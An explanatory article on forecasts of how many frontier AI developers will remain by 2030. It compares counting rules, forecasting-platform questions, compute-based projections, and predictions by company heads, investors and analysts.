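# Forecasts of consolidation among frontier AI developers

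## What counts as a frontier developer and as consolidation

A frontier AI developer is an organisation whose best general-purpose model is the best in the world or close to it. Most such models are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and other data and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. A small group of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, builds the strongest models, and many investors, forecasters and company heads have predicted that fewer of these companies will remain by 2030. A drop in the number of independently controlled frontier developers is usually called consolidation, and it can happen when developers merge, are bought, stop building frontier models or fall behind.

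These predictions are hard to compare because they use different rules for what to count. Depending on the rule, the world had from two to eight frontier developers in December 2026.

### Training and serving a frontier model

A model starts as a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers run trillions of words through it and gradually adjust the numbers so that it predicts the next word better, then train it further on tasks with scored answers, such as programming problems. Training is commonly measured by compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would take about five months on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips operating at 40% of their rated speed. Epoch also finds that the training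 compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

The final training run is only part of the research bill. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments, and other developers show the same pattern. Research is a fixed cost, which a developer must pay before the first sale. Serving the model adds a marginal cost, because each word of an answer takes another pass through the network. OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and serving. Its total capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and it has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Anthropic's bill has grown even faster, from $433 million for the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone,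 according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

### The field in December 2026

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter scoreboard from late November, describes a race between only Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best public models tie at about 174 on Epoch's capabilities index.

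SpaceX and Meta are behind the leaders. SpaceX absorbed Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026 and now develops the Grok models, while Meta develops the Muse models. Amazon, Nvidia and France's Mistral also train their own models. China has far more developers. Gul names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and several others, including Meituan, a food-delivery company that trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

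Some well-funded start-ups have not yet reached the frontier. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* reports that Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion and released nothing. Reflection AI's first open-weight model, released in October, scored 30 on an index where the fifth-place score was 54. These companies matter to any forecast of the number of frontier developers, because a new entrant can offset an exit.

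### Four ways of counting

**Training compute.** Forecasting questions often use the term "leading labs", as in *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) on the public forecasting site Metaculus. A lab usually qualifies if it has done a training run in the last two years that used at least 1/100 of the compute of the largest run up to that time. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Eight developers meet it, according to estimates in Epoch AI's model data and an earlier Epoch AI list of very large models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceX, Meta, Alibaba, Huawei and Moonshot.

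That total could easily change. Moonshot barely qualifies with Kimi K2.5, at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 miss the threshold by less than a fifth, a small margin given that Epoch labels its own Grok 4 estimate "speculative". Most 2026 models have no public estimate. If the fivefold trend has held since Grok 4, the largest run is now near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a new run would need about 5 × 10²⁵ to qualify, and no Chinese model with an estimate on either list would reach that. Read literally, the test sets a much lower threshold for a run from just before Grok-3 appeared in February 2025, so a few more developers could qualify for some weeks yet.

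Compute is also a weak guide to quality. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but assessors did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4, used about one eighty-sixth as much compute, and scores about the same on Epoch's index.

Under a fixed compute threshold, the number of qualifying models grows as computing gets cheaper. Grok-3 was the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Epoch AI's study of training times instead used the five largest models at any time. That rule works for studying trends, but it can't be used to forecast the number of developers because it fixes the number of places in advance. Some early lists also look odd now. According to Manifold's *Will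 three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, a Metaculus rule in April 2023 counted Microsoft as a frontier lab and put Yandex and Hugging Face about one tenfold increase in compute short of qualifying.

**Months behind the best model** is the measure closest to what most people mean by "frontier", but the gap depends on how it is calculated. New models arrive in jumps, so a trailing model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 lists three options in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*: compare the trailing model with the nearest leading model above it, with the nearest one below it, or with a smooth line through all the leading models. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) on Epoch's index, so it was eight months behind if compared with GPT-5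 and five if compared with Gemini 3 Pro.

The choice of test matters more. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, came out on 16 July 2026 and scored 57 on the index in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). The leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. It had taken first place on 9 June, when no other model scored above 56, so by that measure Moonshot was about five weeks behind. Eight days after K3's release, Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported a test of hacking skill on which K3 scored 32.2% and the top US models averaged 76.2%.

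A limit of three months behind the leading model probably leaves only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though Meta may also qualify, since its Muse Spark model trailed by about two months on Epoch AI's index in April. Chinese developers fall outside that limit on the same index, having lagged by an average of seven months since 2023 and never by less than four. A six-month limit includes roughly the top seven labs in the September ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026), which put Google seventh, behind Meta, SpaceX, Moonshot and Z.ai. Google was one of three leaders in November, so the exact order in any ranking deserves little weight.

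**Market share.** Parekh puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of that combined total, so even if one of them took all the Chinese revenue, it would hold less than a tenth of the market. Google's share is hard to measure because its income from models is mixed with income from search, advertising and cloud computing. Shares of use look quite different. Gul reports that Xiaomi's models reached nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, within a year of their first release.

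**Independence of control.** A developer is independent if it can decide to train its next model without another company's consent. Of the seven labs within six months of the best, three are divisions of larger companies: Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceX's AI arm. No rival developer controls them, so a forecaster interested in competition between model makers should count them. Counting only stand-alone AI companies leaves four.

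Even those four depend on others. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and that SpaceX now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Renting from a competitor is not the same as being controlled by it, but the difference can be small. According to FutureSearch, Reflection AI pays SpaceX $150 million a month under a lease that either side can end on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore halt Reflection's training without buying any of its shares.

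| Rule | Developers that pass, December 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A run in the last two years with at least 1/100 of Grok 4's compute | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceX, Meta, Alibaba, Huawei, Moonshot | 8 |
| Within about three months of the best model | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 3, perhaps 4 |
| Within about six months of the best model | The same three, Meta, SpaceX, Moonshot, Z.ai | about 7 |
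| At least a tenth of revenue from models | Anthropic, OpenAI, possibly Google | 2 or 3 |
| Within about six months, and a stand-alone company | Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, Z.ai | 4 |

So a prediction that three frontier developers will remain in 2030 could mean a drop from eight, no change, or one new entrant. DeepSeek, probably the Chinese developer best known abroad, appears in none of the rows.

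### Routes to consolidation

Consolidation is easy to identify when one frontier developer merges with or buys another, because the number of frontier developers falls by one on a known date.

In a licence-and-hire deal, a larger company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. Microsoft did this with Inflection in 2024. The start-up still exists legally, so the number of companies stays the same, but the people who could have built its next frontier model now work elsewhere. For forecasting purposes this is an exit, and a forecast question limited to acquisitions will not count it.

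Retreat means a developer stops training frontier models and turns to other work, such as selling smaller models or other companies' products. Few firms announce it. Under the two-year compute test, such a company can stay on the list long after it has stopped training frontier models.

A developer can also fall behind while its business does well. FutureSearch thinks Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, may become a great business without ever holding the frontier. This route is the hardest to score because it can reverse within weeks. In early June 2026 only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model above 50 on Artificial Analysis' index, so a count then would have shown a duopoly, but by 17 July six labs had one. Most leads at the very top have also been short. In Epoch AI's record, GPT-4 stayed in first place for about a year from March 2023, but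 the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. A sensible forecast would count a developer out only after it had stayed behind for a set period, perhaps a year.

### The case of xAI and SpaceX

SpaceX's purchase of xAI fits none of these routes neatly. Tamsut (2026) reported in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* that Musk, who owned both companies, announced the deal on 2 February 2026. In *Elon Musk's SpaceX acquires xAI, merging his two most ambitious companies*, Isidore wrote that recent share sales had valued SpaceX at $800 billion and xAI at $230 billion, and read the merger as a possible sign of how much cash xAI needed to compete.

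xAI did lose its independence as a company. A question worded "Will another company acquire a frontier developer in 2026?" should resolve yes. But SpaceX had no frontier model of its own, the same man was in charge before and after, and the Grok models kept coming: Grok 4.5, released in July, scored 54 on Artificial Analysis' index, fourth among the labs. The number of independently controlled frontier developers was the same in March as in January. On the definition above, then, this was a purchase without consolidation. Had Google or Meta been the buyer, the number would have dropped by one even if Grok had survived as a brand.

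The deal may even have kept the number of frontier developers from falling. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI as having billions of dollars in debt and little revenue. A day earlier, Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) presented the merger as a way for Musk to compete harder. Both accounts can be true, and nobody can observe how xAI would have fared without the merger. A forecaster who treats every takeover as a step towards fewer developers will misjudge those that keep a struggling developer in business.

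### Consolidation and concentration

Concentration is how unequally developers divide sales, use or computing power among themselves. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared percentage market shares, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Take five developers:

- 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%: HHI = 5 × 20² = 2,000
- 60%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%: HHI = 60² + 4 × 10² = 4,000

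Concentration doubles from the first line to the second, but the number of developers stays at five. If one of the five had left instead and the other four had split the market evenly, the HHI would be only 2,500, although that is a clear case of consolidation. The two measures can also move in opposite directions, so a forecast of revenue shares cannot replace a forecast of the number of developers.

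## Forecasting platforms and statistical projections

No forecasting site or expert panel appears to have asked how many frontier developers there will be in 2030. The closest published forecasts concern the number of labs at the end of 2025, the number of newcomers before 2030 and the chance of a merger by the end of 2027. Two research teams have also projected how many large models developers will train, which is easier to extrapolate than the number of developers.

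In June 2026, Metaculus had an open question about the leading AI labs' revenue in 2030. Nine forecasters gave a 70% chance that the top two labs' annualised revenue would exceed $1 trillion. This could happen whether there were two frontier developers or ten, so the forecast doesn't measure consolidation.

### The number of labs at the end of 2025

The most direct question was *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?*, which the Metaculus users dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred opened in May 2023. Each forecaster enters a probability distribution, and the site combines them into one. In December 2024, 27 people had taken part, and the combined forecast had a median of 5.2 labs, with its middle half running from 3.8 to 7.0. By September 2025 the median was 5.6 (4.2 to 7.7, 52 forecasters), and in November it was 6 (4.6 to 8.1, 67 forecasters).

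The forecast rose but became no more precise. Its interquartile range was 3.2 labs in December 2024 and 3.4 labs eleven months later, with less than two months left. Little could still change at the labs in that time, so some of the spread probably came from forecasts that nobody had updated, and the rest from doubt about which labs met the rule.

The rule seems to have been based on training compute. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, copied the list of labs that qualified for a companion question in April 2023: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would have qualified with roughly ten times more compute.

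Two other companion questions resolved early. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) resolved Yes in September 2023, and *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) resolved Yes in May 2024. The China question was already open in September 2023 and stayed open, so the first newcomer was probably from another country. If so, at least six labs had passed the test at some point by May 2024, not counting Meta or xAI. A median of 5.2 that December makes sense only if forecasters expected several labs to drop out again, or if many forecasters weren't following the rule closely.

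No widely available source reports how Metaculus resolved the count. On Manifold, a market on the same number stood at 6.5 in mid-December 2025, up from 5.3 in October. If the true count was close to the eight developers that pass a similar compute test in December 2026, the Metaculus forecasters underestimated it by about two labs.

### Newcomers before 2030

Since May 2024, forecasters on Metaculus have also estimated how many new labs will become "leading labs" before 2030 and within two years of their founding. The term probably comes from *AI safety forecasting questions* (Sempere, 2023), which defines it by the same two-year test of one-hundredth of the compute used in the largest training run. Sempere and others at Arb Research, a research consultancy, identified the questions behind the Future of AI series, according to *Metaculus launches Future of AI series based on research*.

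| New leading labs | Early 2025 (14 forecasters) | November 2025 (33) | June 2026 (41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 43.8% | 40.8% | 49.8% |
| 2 or 3 | 37.9% | 44.9% | 32.9% |
| 4 or 5 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| 6 or more | 6.8% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

The June figures from Metaculus are the latest available. The most likely bracket has changed twice, but the average, calculated from the midpoint of each bracket, is about two newcomers in all three columns. Only 41 people forecast on this question, compared with about 1,900 on Metaculus's question about when the first general AI system will arrive.

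The two-year limit rules out most of the start-ups people have in mind. Reflection AI's two years ended in March 2026 and Safe Superintelligence's in June. FutureSearch has forecast when each of six such companies will first have a frontier model, defined as one in the top five on a recognised index. If a lab releases nothing, its model counts if reporting and independent expert opinion indicate that it is in that class. The median dates run from April 2031 for Safe Superintelligence to June 2039 for AMI Labs, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun leads. FutureSearch gives each of the six less than a 10% chance of having a frontier model within two years of its founding.

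Metaculus forecasters nevertheless put a 50% probability on two or more newcomers. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the compute test is easy to pass and a start-up could count as a "leading lab" under it without rivalling OpenAI. A run one-hundredth the size of Grok 4's would take about five months on 1,000 H100 chips. If the largest run is now ten times bigger, 10,000 chips would be enough in the same time. Reflection's lease from SpaceX should provide far more than that, but its first model fell well short of the top five.

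A Manifold market required a much stronger model but defined "new" more loosely. In April 2025, traders in *Will a new lab create a top-performing AI frontier model before 2028?* gave a 90% chance that a new lab would take first place or a clear second. "New" meant any organisation outside a list of nine names, so Alibaba would count despite its age. One trader asked whether DeepSeek's R1 had already qualified, and the market's creator wanted to see more results first. Others pointed out that if the best model had open weights, dozens of organisations could fine-tune it and share first place. The creator at first thought such versions should count but then excluded them, so traders who bought before and after this exchange were betting on somewhat different questions.

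### Mergers

Manifold's *Will any two top AI labs merge by EOY 2027?* covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. It resolves Yes only if one of the five acquires another or two of them do something that is clearly a merger in all but name. Partnerships, minority stakes and hiring staff are not enough by themselves. A deal that has not closed by the deadline can still count if it is clearly approved and going ahead.

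The market's price implied a 47% chance in October 2025 and 9% in a copy from December. Only 12 people had traded, using 489 units of play money in total, so one modest bet could have caused much of the drop. One automated account had placed an order to buy Yes at 77%, although its comment gave an estimate of around 25%. It also treated the deadline as almost four years away.

The lower price is easier to believe. Five companies make ten possible pairs, so 9% is just under 1% per pair over two years. No two of the five had merged by early December 2026. SpaceX's purchase of xAI does not settle the market, because SpaceX was not on the list. The market also covers only a few of the ways the number of developers could fall. It would still resolve No if Alibaba bought Moonshot or Meta gave up on frontier models.

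### From computing power to model counts

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the number of large models through 2028 by running a calculation 1,000 times, drawing different values for the uncertain inputs each time.

1. **Total compute.** They expected the computing used for all AI work to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This combines a historical growth rate of 6.3 with another researcher's forecast of 3.4, which they gave three times the weight: (3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1.
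2. **Training.** They allotted 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to serving models, experiments and other uses.
3. **The largest model.** They let the year's biggest run take between 5% and 50% of all training compute, with values around 16% typical.
4. **Smaller models.** In data for 2017 to 2023, each tenfold step down in model size received about a tenth as much compute in total. Models within one order of magnitude of the largest therefore get about 90%.
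5. **Counting.** They drew models at random within each size range until those models had used up its compute.

For each year from 2025 to 2028, the median projection was 14 to 16 new models within one order of magnitude of the largest training run. The 90% ranges were wide, with lower bounds of 6 or 7 models and upper bounds of 25 to 35. The projected number of models above a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP rose much faster, to a median of 81 by the end of 2028.

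A rough version of the last three steps gives the same answer. If the largest model uses 16% of training compute, the other models within a factor of ten use between 1.6% and 16% each. With sizes spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 6.2%. These models share 90% of the compute, so there are roughly 15 of them (90 / 6.2).

Total compute cancels out of that calculation, so the projection stays flat while computing grows fourfold a year. The result depends mostly on the largest model's share, which Kumar and Manning treat as a measure of concentration. At a share of 50%, at most two developers could train at the largest scale, and at 5%, twenty could. They gave small shares more weight because they expected more developers to join, and named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as examples. The figure of 14 to 16 models is therefore not independent evidence that the field will stay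 crowded.

Those examples have also aged badly: of the three, only xAI, now part of SpaceX, passes the one-hundredth compute test today.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside its 90% range. This is limited support for the method, because they had used data from those years to build the projection and the ranges were wide. For 2023 the range was 5 to 35 models, and the actual count was 11.

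Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates the compute used in the largest training run by multiplying the money spent on the largest cluster of chips by the computing each dollar buys and by the length of the run. It then projects the total number of notable models (those that are widely used, highly cited, costly, state of the art or historically important) and how many will use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. It estimates the compute of the remaining models from past data on how compute varies between models.

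| Epoch scenario for 2030 | Cost of largest cluster | Notable models that year | Of these, near the largest run | All models so far above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 528 |

The conservative scenario is the most useful for forecasting consolidation among developers. In it, only one or two developers keep investing at the largest scale, but 61 models still pass 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. In the median scenario, the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year from Grok 4, so 10²⁶ FLOP would be about one five-thousandth of the largest run by the start of 2030. Most of the 235 models in that scenario would then be old or small.

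The number of models near the frontier is a poor guide to the number of developers there, since one company can train several. Moonshot alone released Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K3 between January and July 2026. Epoch counts versions built on the same underlying training run, such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1, as one model, so Moonshot's three releases may add fewer than three to Epoch's count. But fifteen models a year could still come from fifteen developers or from three developers with five each.

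The number of models near the largest training run is also an uncertain input. Epoch describes the historical trend as weak, with a median of only 3 such models a year since 2010. To check its scenarios, Epoch asked 13 of its staff in March 2025 how many there would be in 2027. This survey is probably the closest thing to an expert panel on consolidation, but it asked about models, and Epoch lists the number of developers as something still to be forecast.

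Kumar and Manning's median projection for the end of 2026 was 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch's was around 30. Nobody can score these projections properly yet. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) points out that developers often keep the exact compute secret. Even for 2023, Epoch had compute figures for only 44 of 70 notable models, so a count of models known to exceed the threshold is a minimum. Missing information also affects the Metaculus question on newcomers if it uses Sempere's definition, because a start-up that releases nothing might qualify without outsiders knowing.

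### A rough count for 2030

These forecasts can be combined into a range, with one large assumption. Start with the eight developers that pass the one-hundredth compute test in December 2026, and count forward three years to 1 January 2030, when Metaculus's question on newcomers closes:

number in 2030 = 8 × (1 − annual exit rate)³ + entrants

The exit rate is an assumption with little data behind it. A middle value of 10% a year seems reasonable, with 5% and 20% as alternatives. Of the four labs that qualified in April 2023, only Microsoft is missing from today's eight, a rate of 7.5% a year. But those four were the strongest labs of their time, and the comparison misses developers that arrived later and have since left. In *The Intelligence Consolidation*, tmychow describes the rise and fall of dozens of frontier labs in three years. That count must use a very broad definition of a frontier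 lab, but weaker labs probably do leave faster than the original four did. Mergers add little to the exit rate, because a 9% chance of one merger among five companies over two years removes about 1% of them a year.

The middle case assumes two entrants, the Metaculus average. All eight of today's companies were founded before the question opened, so the newcomers it forecasts are probably still to come, unless forecasters also counted labs that started earlier, such as xAI. The low case assumes no entrants and the high case four. Forecasters gave four or more entrants about a 17% chance, but four would only match the recent pace, since Meta, xAI, Alibaba, Huawei and Moonshot all joined the list after April 2023.

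| Case | Assumed exit rate | Survivors of the eight | Entrants | Total, January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% a year | 4.1 | 0 | about 4 |
| Middle | 10% a year | 5.8 | 2 | about 8 |
| High | 5% a year | 6.9 | 4 | about 11 |

In the middle case, about two developers leave and two arrive. Metaculus forecasters put half their probability on fewer than two newcomers, so at this exit rate a small fall in the number of developers is about as likely as not. Older companies, which the Metaculus question excludes, could make up the difference. DeepSeek and Z.ai are just below the threshold today, but companies that come close do not always reach it. Of the four that were a tenfold increase short of the threshold in April 2023, only Meta is on the current list.

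The range of 4 to 11 is not a confidence interval, and the same total can result from very different patterns of exit and entry. Combining the high exit rate with four entrants also gives eight developers, but half of them would be new.

Counting only developers within about three months of the best model gives a much smaller number. There are three, and the same exit rates would leave between 1.5 and 2.6 of them on average. Replacements would have to come mostly from companies that already train large models, such as Meta or Moonshot. FutureSearch's dates imply only about 1.2 start-ups with a top-five model by January 2030 (assuming the chance rises evenly between the 10% date and the median), and a top-five model can be well over three months behind the best.

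## Predictions by analysts, investors and heads of AI companies

Unlike forecasters on Metaculus, who answer questions written by someone else, people who run, fund or advise AI companies choose their own questions, and they usually leave out the date or the definition. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a figure for the number of developers at least twice: in mid-2025 to John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and in February 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The investor Elad Gil listed the core developers in *AI Market Clarity* in mid-2025. A few months earlier, Trevor Chow, who blogs as tmychow, argued that rising costs would leave room for only a few. The finance writer Igor Pejic counts two in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (2026).

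Two advisory firms have made broader predictions. Gartner (2025), which sells technology market research to vendors and buyers, predicted in October 2025 that there would be consolidation in agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks for a user. *The AI consolidation is coming* (2025), a blog post by the language-technology company Pangeanic, attributes to Gartner a more exact forecast of 75% fewer players by 2029. Fierce Network's *Frenzied investment in AI is headed toward mass consolidation* reports the views of partners at AlixPartners, a consulting firm known for restructuring troubled companies.

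| Who | Date | Predicted number | Horizon | What is counted | Stated reason | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, to Collison | Mid-2025 | 3 to 6 | None given | Companies that can build frontier models and pay their own way | Capability and capital | Runs and part-owns Anthropic |
| Amodei, to Patel | February 2026 | 3, maybe 4 | None given | "Players" in AI, as in cloud computing | Cost and skill needed to enter | Runs and part-owns Anthropic |
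| Gil | Mid-2025 | 7 core developers, 3 or 4 of them clear winners | A year or two | Language-model companies outside China | Capital | Invests in AI start-ups |
| tmychow | Spring 2025 | "A few", if scaling holds | About 2028 | Frontier labs | Training costs outgrow the funders | None declared |
| Pejic | December 2026 | 2 | "Years to come" | Leading language-model developers | Access to capital | Wrote a book on technology investing |
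| Gartner, via Pangeanic | 2025 | 75% fewer | 2029 | The generative AI "technology landscape" | Large platforms absorb smaller vendors | Gartner advises vendors; Pangeanic sells AI services |
| Gartner | October 2025 | No number | "Short term" | Agentic AI vendors | Supply exceeds demand | Advises vendors |
| AlixPartners, via Fierce Network | About 2025 | No number | 12 to 24 months for small start-ups, no date for chip-rental firms | AI start-ups and chip-rental firms | Buyers and investors want returns | Advises companies in difficulty |

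### Forecasts for the whole AI industry

The 75% figure covers much more than frontier developers. Pangeanic says the number of players falls because the biggest cloud companies and software platforms expand and absorb "hybrid cloud vendors", which help customers combine their own servers with rented ones and don't train frontier models. If the landscape had 400 companies, 300 could disappear while all eight developers that pass the one-hundredth compute test survived. Cutting those eight by 75% would leave two, but nobody at Gartner is reported to have forecast that.

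Gartner's own statements are also about the wider industry. In September, Gartner (2025) described the "AI vendor race" as a series of overlapping contests in infrastructure, models, applications and services. In October it forecast that undifferentiated AI companies and their investors would lose, and that incumbents with enough capital to buy technology and staff would win. In Fierce Network's *The great agentic AI consolidation is about to begin*, Gartner analyst Will Sommer was absolutely certain that many agentic AI companies would fail or be acquired, leaving a few dominant providers.

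Sommer's forecast seems hard to disprove because it has no date and no numbers for "many" and "few". Sommer cited Salesforce's deal with Informatica, SAP's with SmartRecruiters, and ServiceNow's with Moveworks as early evidence, but none of those six companies is a frontier developer.

Gartner has mostly described the current market for models, and the statements cited here don't forecast how many frontier developers will survive. In March 2025, Gartner (2025) noted that model providers were investing billions annually although many buyers were disappointed with the results, and expected this to last through 2026. Later that year, its *Innovation Guide for Generative AI Model Providers* (2025) called the market already highly concentrated, because few companies have the necessary data, computing power and engineers. In July 2026, Gartner (2026) expected more models to enter the market and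 buyers to turn to platforms that help them choose. This is consistent with the 2025 guide, since a few large developers can coexist with a growing number of small models.

In July, Gartner forecast that worldwide spending on generative AI models would be about $28 billion in all of 2026. Pejic puts revenue for the third quarter alone at $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. Either Gartner's category leaves out most of what the two companies sell, or its forecast was much too low.

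Mario Ribera, a partner at AlixPartners, said that corporate technology chiefs were managing about 60 AI tools each, and that vendors unable to show a return would have to look for a buyer or another exit within 12 to 24 months. Many of these vendors use language models that they don't own. If they failed, the frontier developers would lose some customers, but the number of frontier developers would stay the same.

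Fierce Network's reporter concluded that small start-ups would consolidate first, then "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, and that consolidation among the largest platforms might take several more years. This sequence is plausible because the largest platforms can wait longest. If it holds, a wave of start-up failures in 2027 would be very weak evidence about whether the number of frontier developers was falling.

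### The case for three or four developers

Amodei told Patel that he expects AI to settle at three or four large suppliers, as cloud computing has. He argued that monopolies such as Facebook usually grow out of network effects, where each new user makes a service more useful to the others, while high entry costs produce a small group of companies. He said cloud computing has few suppliers because a newcomer needs both a great deal of money and rare skills. An investor who gave a challenger $100 billion would be betting that it could learn everything the incumbents already know how to do, and its success would lower profits for everyone, including the challenger.

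Amodei also expects AI developers to compete less directly than cloud companies. Cloud services are much alike, but Claude, GPT and Gemini differ in style and even in the kinds of programming they do well. When a few firms sell different products, competition should leave each of them some profit, as in the Cournot model of oligopoly that Amodei mentions.

Differentiation supports the claim about profits better than the claim about the number of developers. If buyers want different things from different models, a fifth or sixth developer could survive by serving a niche, and the AI market should support more companies than cloud computing does.

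The cloud market is also less closed than it appears in the comparison. A shortage of AI chips let the neoclouds in despite the high costs that were supposed to keep new companies out, and SpaceX has become a supplier too. The neoclouds' entry may be temporary. Andrej Danis of AlixPartners expects them to struggle once chip supply catches up, because they pay more than the big cloud companies for capital, land and energy, and their chips last only two or three years.

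Patel objected that a developer makes money only while its model is better than the alternatives, so it has to keep paying for the next one. He thought a developer that stopped training would keep its margins for about two months. Amodei replied that training budgets must eventually level off, because computing power is growing threefold a year and the economy can't keep up. Developers could then, he said, cover the cost of each new model from current sales.

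Patel's other objection was that AI research depends heavily on raw intellectual ability, which powerful AI would make abundant, and that improvements in AI algorithms already spread unusually fast. Amodei had conceded that if AI models can build AI models, the ability to make them could spread throughout the economy, but thought this would commoditise every industry at once, and only long after AI had become extremely capable.

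That answer is hasty because AI could remove the shortage of research skill well before it transforms every other industry. A newcomer with money and chips would then face only the other half of the barrier Amodei describes, the cost of computing, so the number of developers might rise without becoming large.

Roughly three or four developers are now within three months of the best model, and Patel spoke of three leading firms in the interview. By that measure, Amodei's forecast of three or four would mean that consolidation has already finished, while by the compute test it would mean that half of today's eight developers drop out.

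Amodei's earlier range of three to six referred to companies that can build frontier models and have enough capital to "plausibly bootstrap themselves". Amodei told Collison that the industry might be close to its final set of players, though their roles could still change. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX probably all meet Amodei's definition now, which puts the count at five, within the range. But the range is wide, and Amodei qualified it with "depending on how you count".

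### A settled core group

Gil reached a similar view for different reasons. Gil listed seven core developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Three or four of them were clearly ahead on benchmarks and in use by businesses. Winning took many billions of dollars, and the large cloud companies had a reason to supply the money because every successful AI developer increased their cloud sales. Gil therefore thought that few new companies would join the group unless somebody made a breakthrough that did not spread quickly.

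About a year and a half later, five of the seven developers Gil named are among the eight that pass the compute test, counting xAI as part of SpaceX; the exceptions are Microsoft and Mistral. This comparison doesn't measure an exit rate, because Gil didn't apply a compute test and Mistral might have failed one in 2025. Gil's prediction about newcomers has been more accurate. He expected Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines to find a new approach, keep raising money or be acquired, and neither has reached the frontier.

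The other three developers in today's eight are Alibaba, Huawei and Moonshot. Gil mentioned Alibaba's and Moonshot's models as strong performers but left Chinese open models for another post. His list therefore leaves out China, the country with the most challengers, which can make the core group look settled.

### Rising costs and investors who back everyone

tmychow tried to work out how much money a developer would need in 2028 if progress continued at the pace between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. GPT-4 cost about $63 million to train. The 2028 model would need around 300 times as much spending, or $19 billion for one run. But a developer has to pay for a whole data centre before it can start, and tmychow put that at 8 to 16 times the cost of the run, depending on how far the building's total cost exceeds the price of its chips. The result was $152 billion to $304 billion.

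Those sums are large even for the biggest technology companies, which tmychow identified as the main funders of AI labs. The lower figure would have used all of Microsoft's cash plus a year of its free cash flow. tmychow expected spending on the scale of $200 billion about two years earlier than Epoch AI's median scenario, which has the largest cluster costing that much in 2030.

The estimate still looks reasonable, but the assumption about who pays is now less well supported. According to Pejic, Anthropic raised $107 billion from its November 2026 flotation and a private placement. That is about 70% of tmychow's lower figure, and much of it came from the stock market. So at least one stand-alone developer can raise money on the scale that tmychow thought would strain Microsoft.

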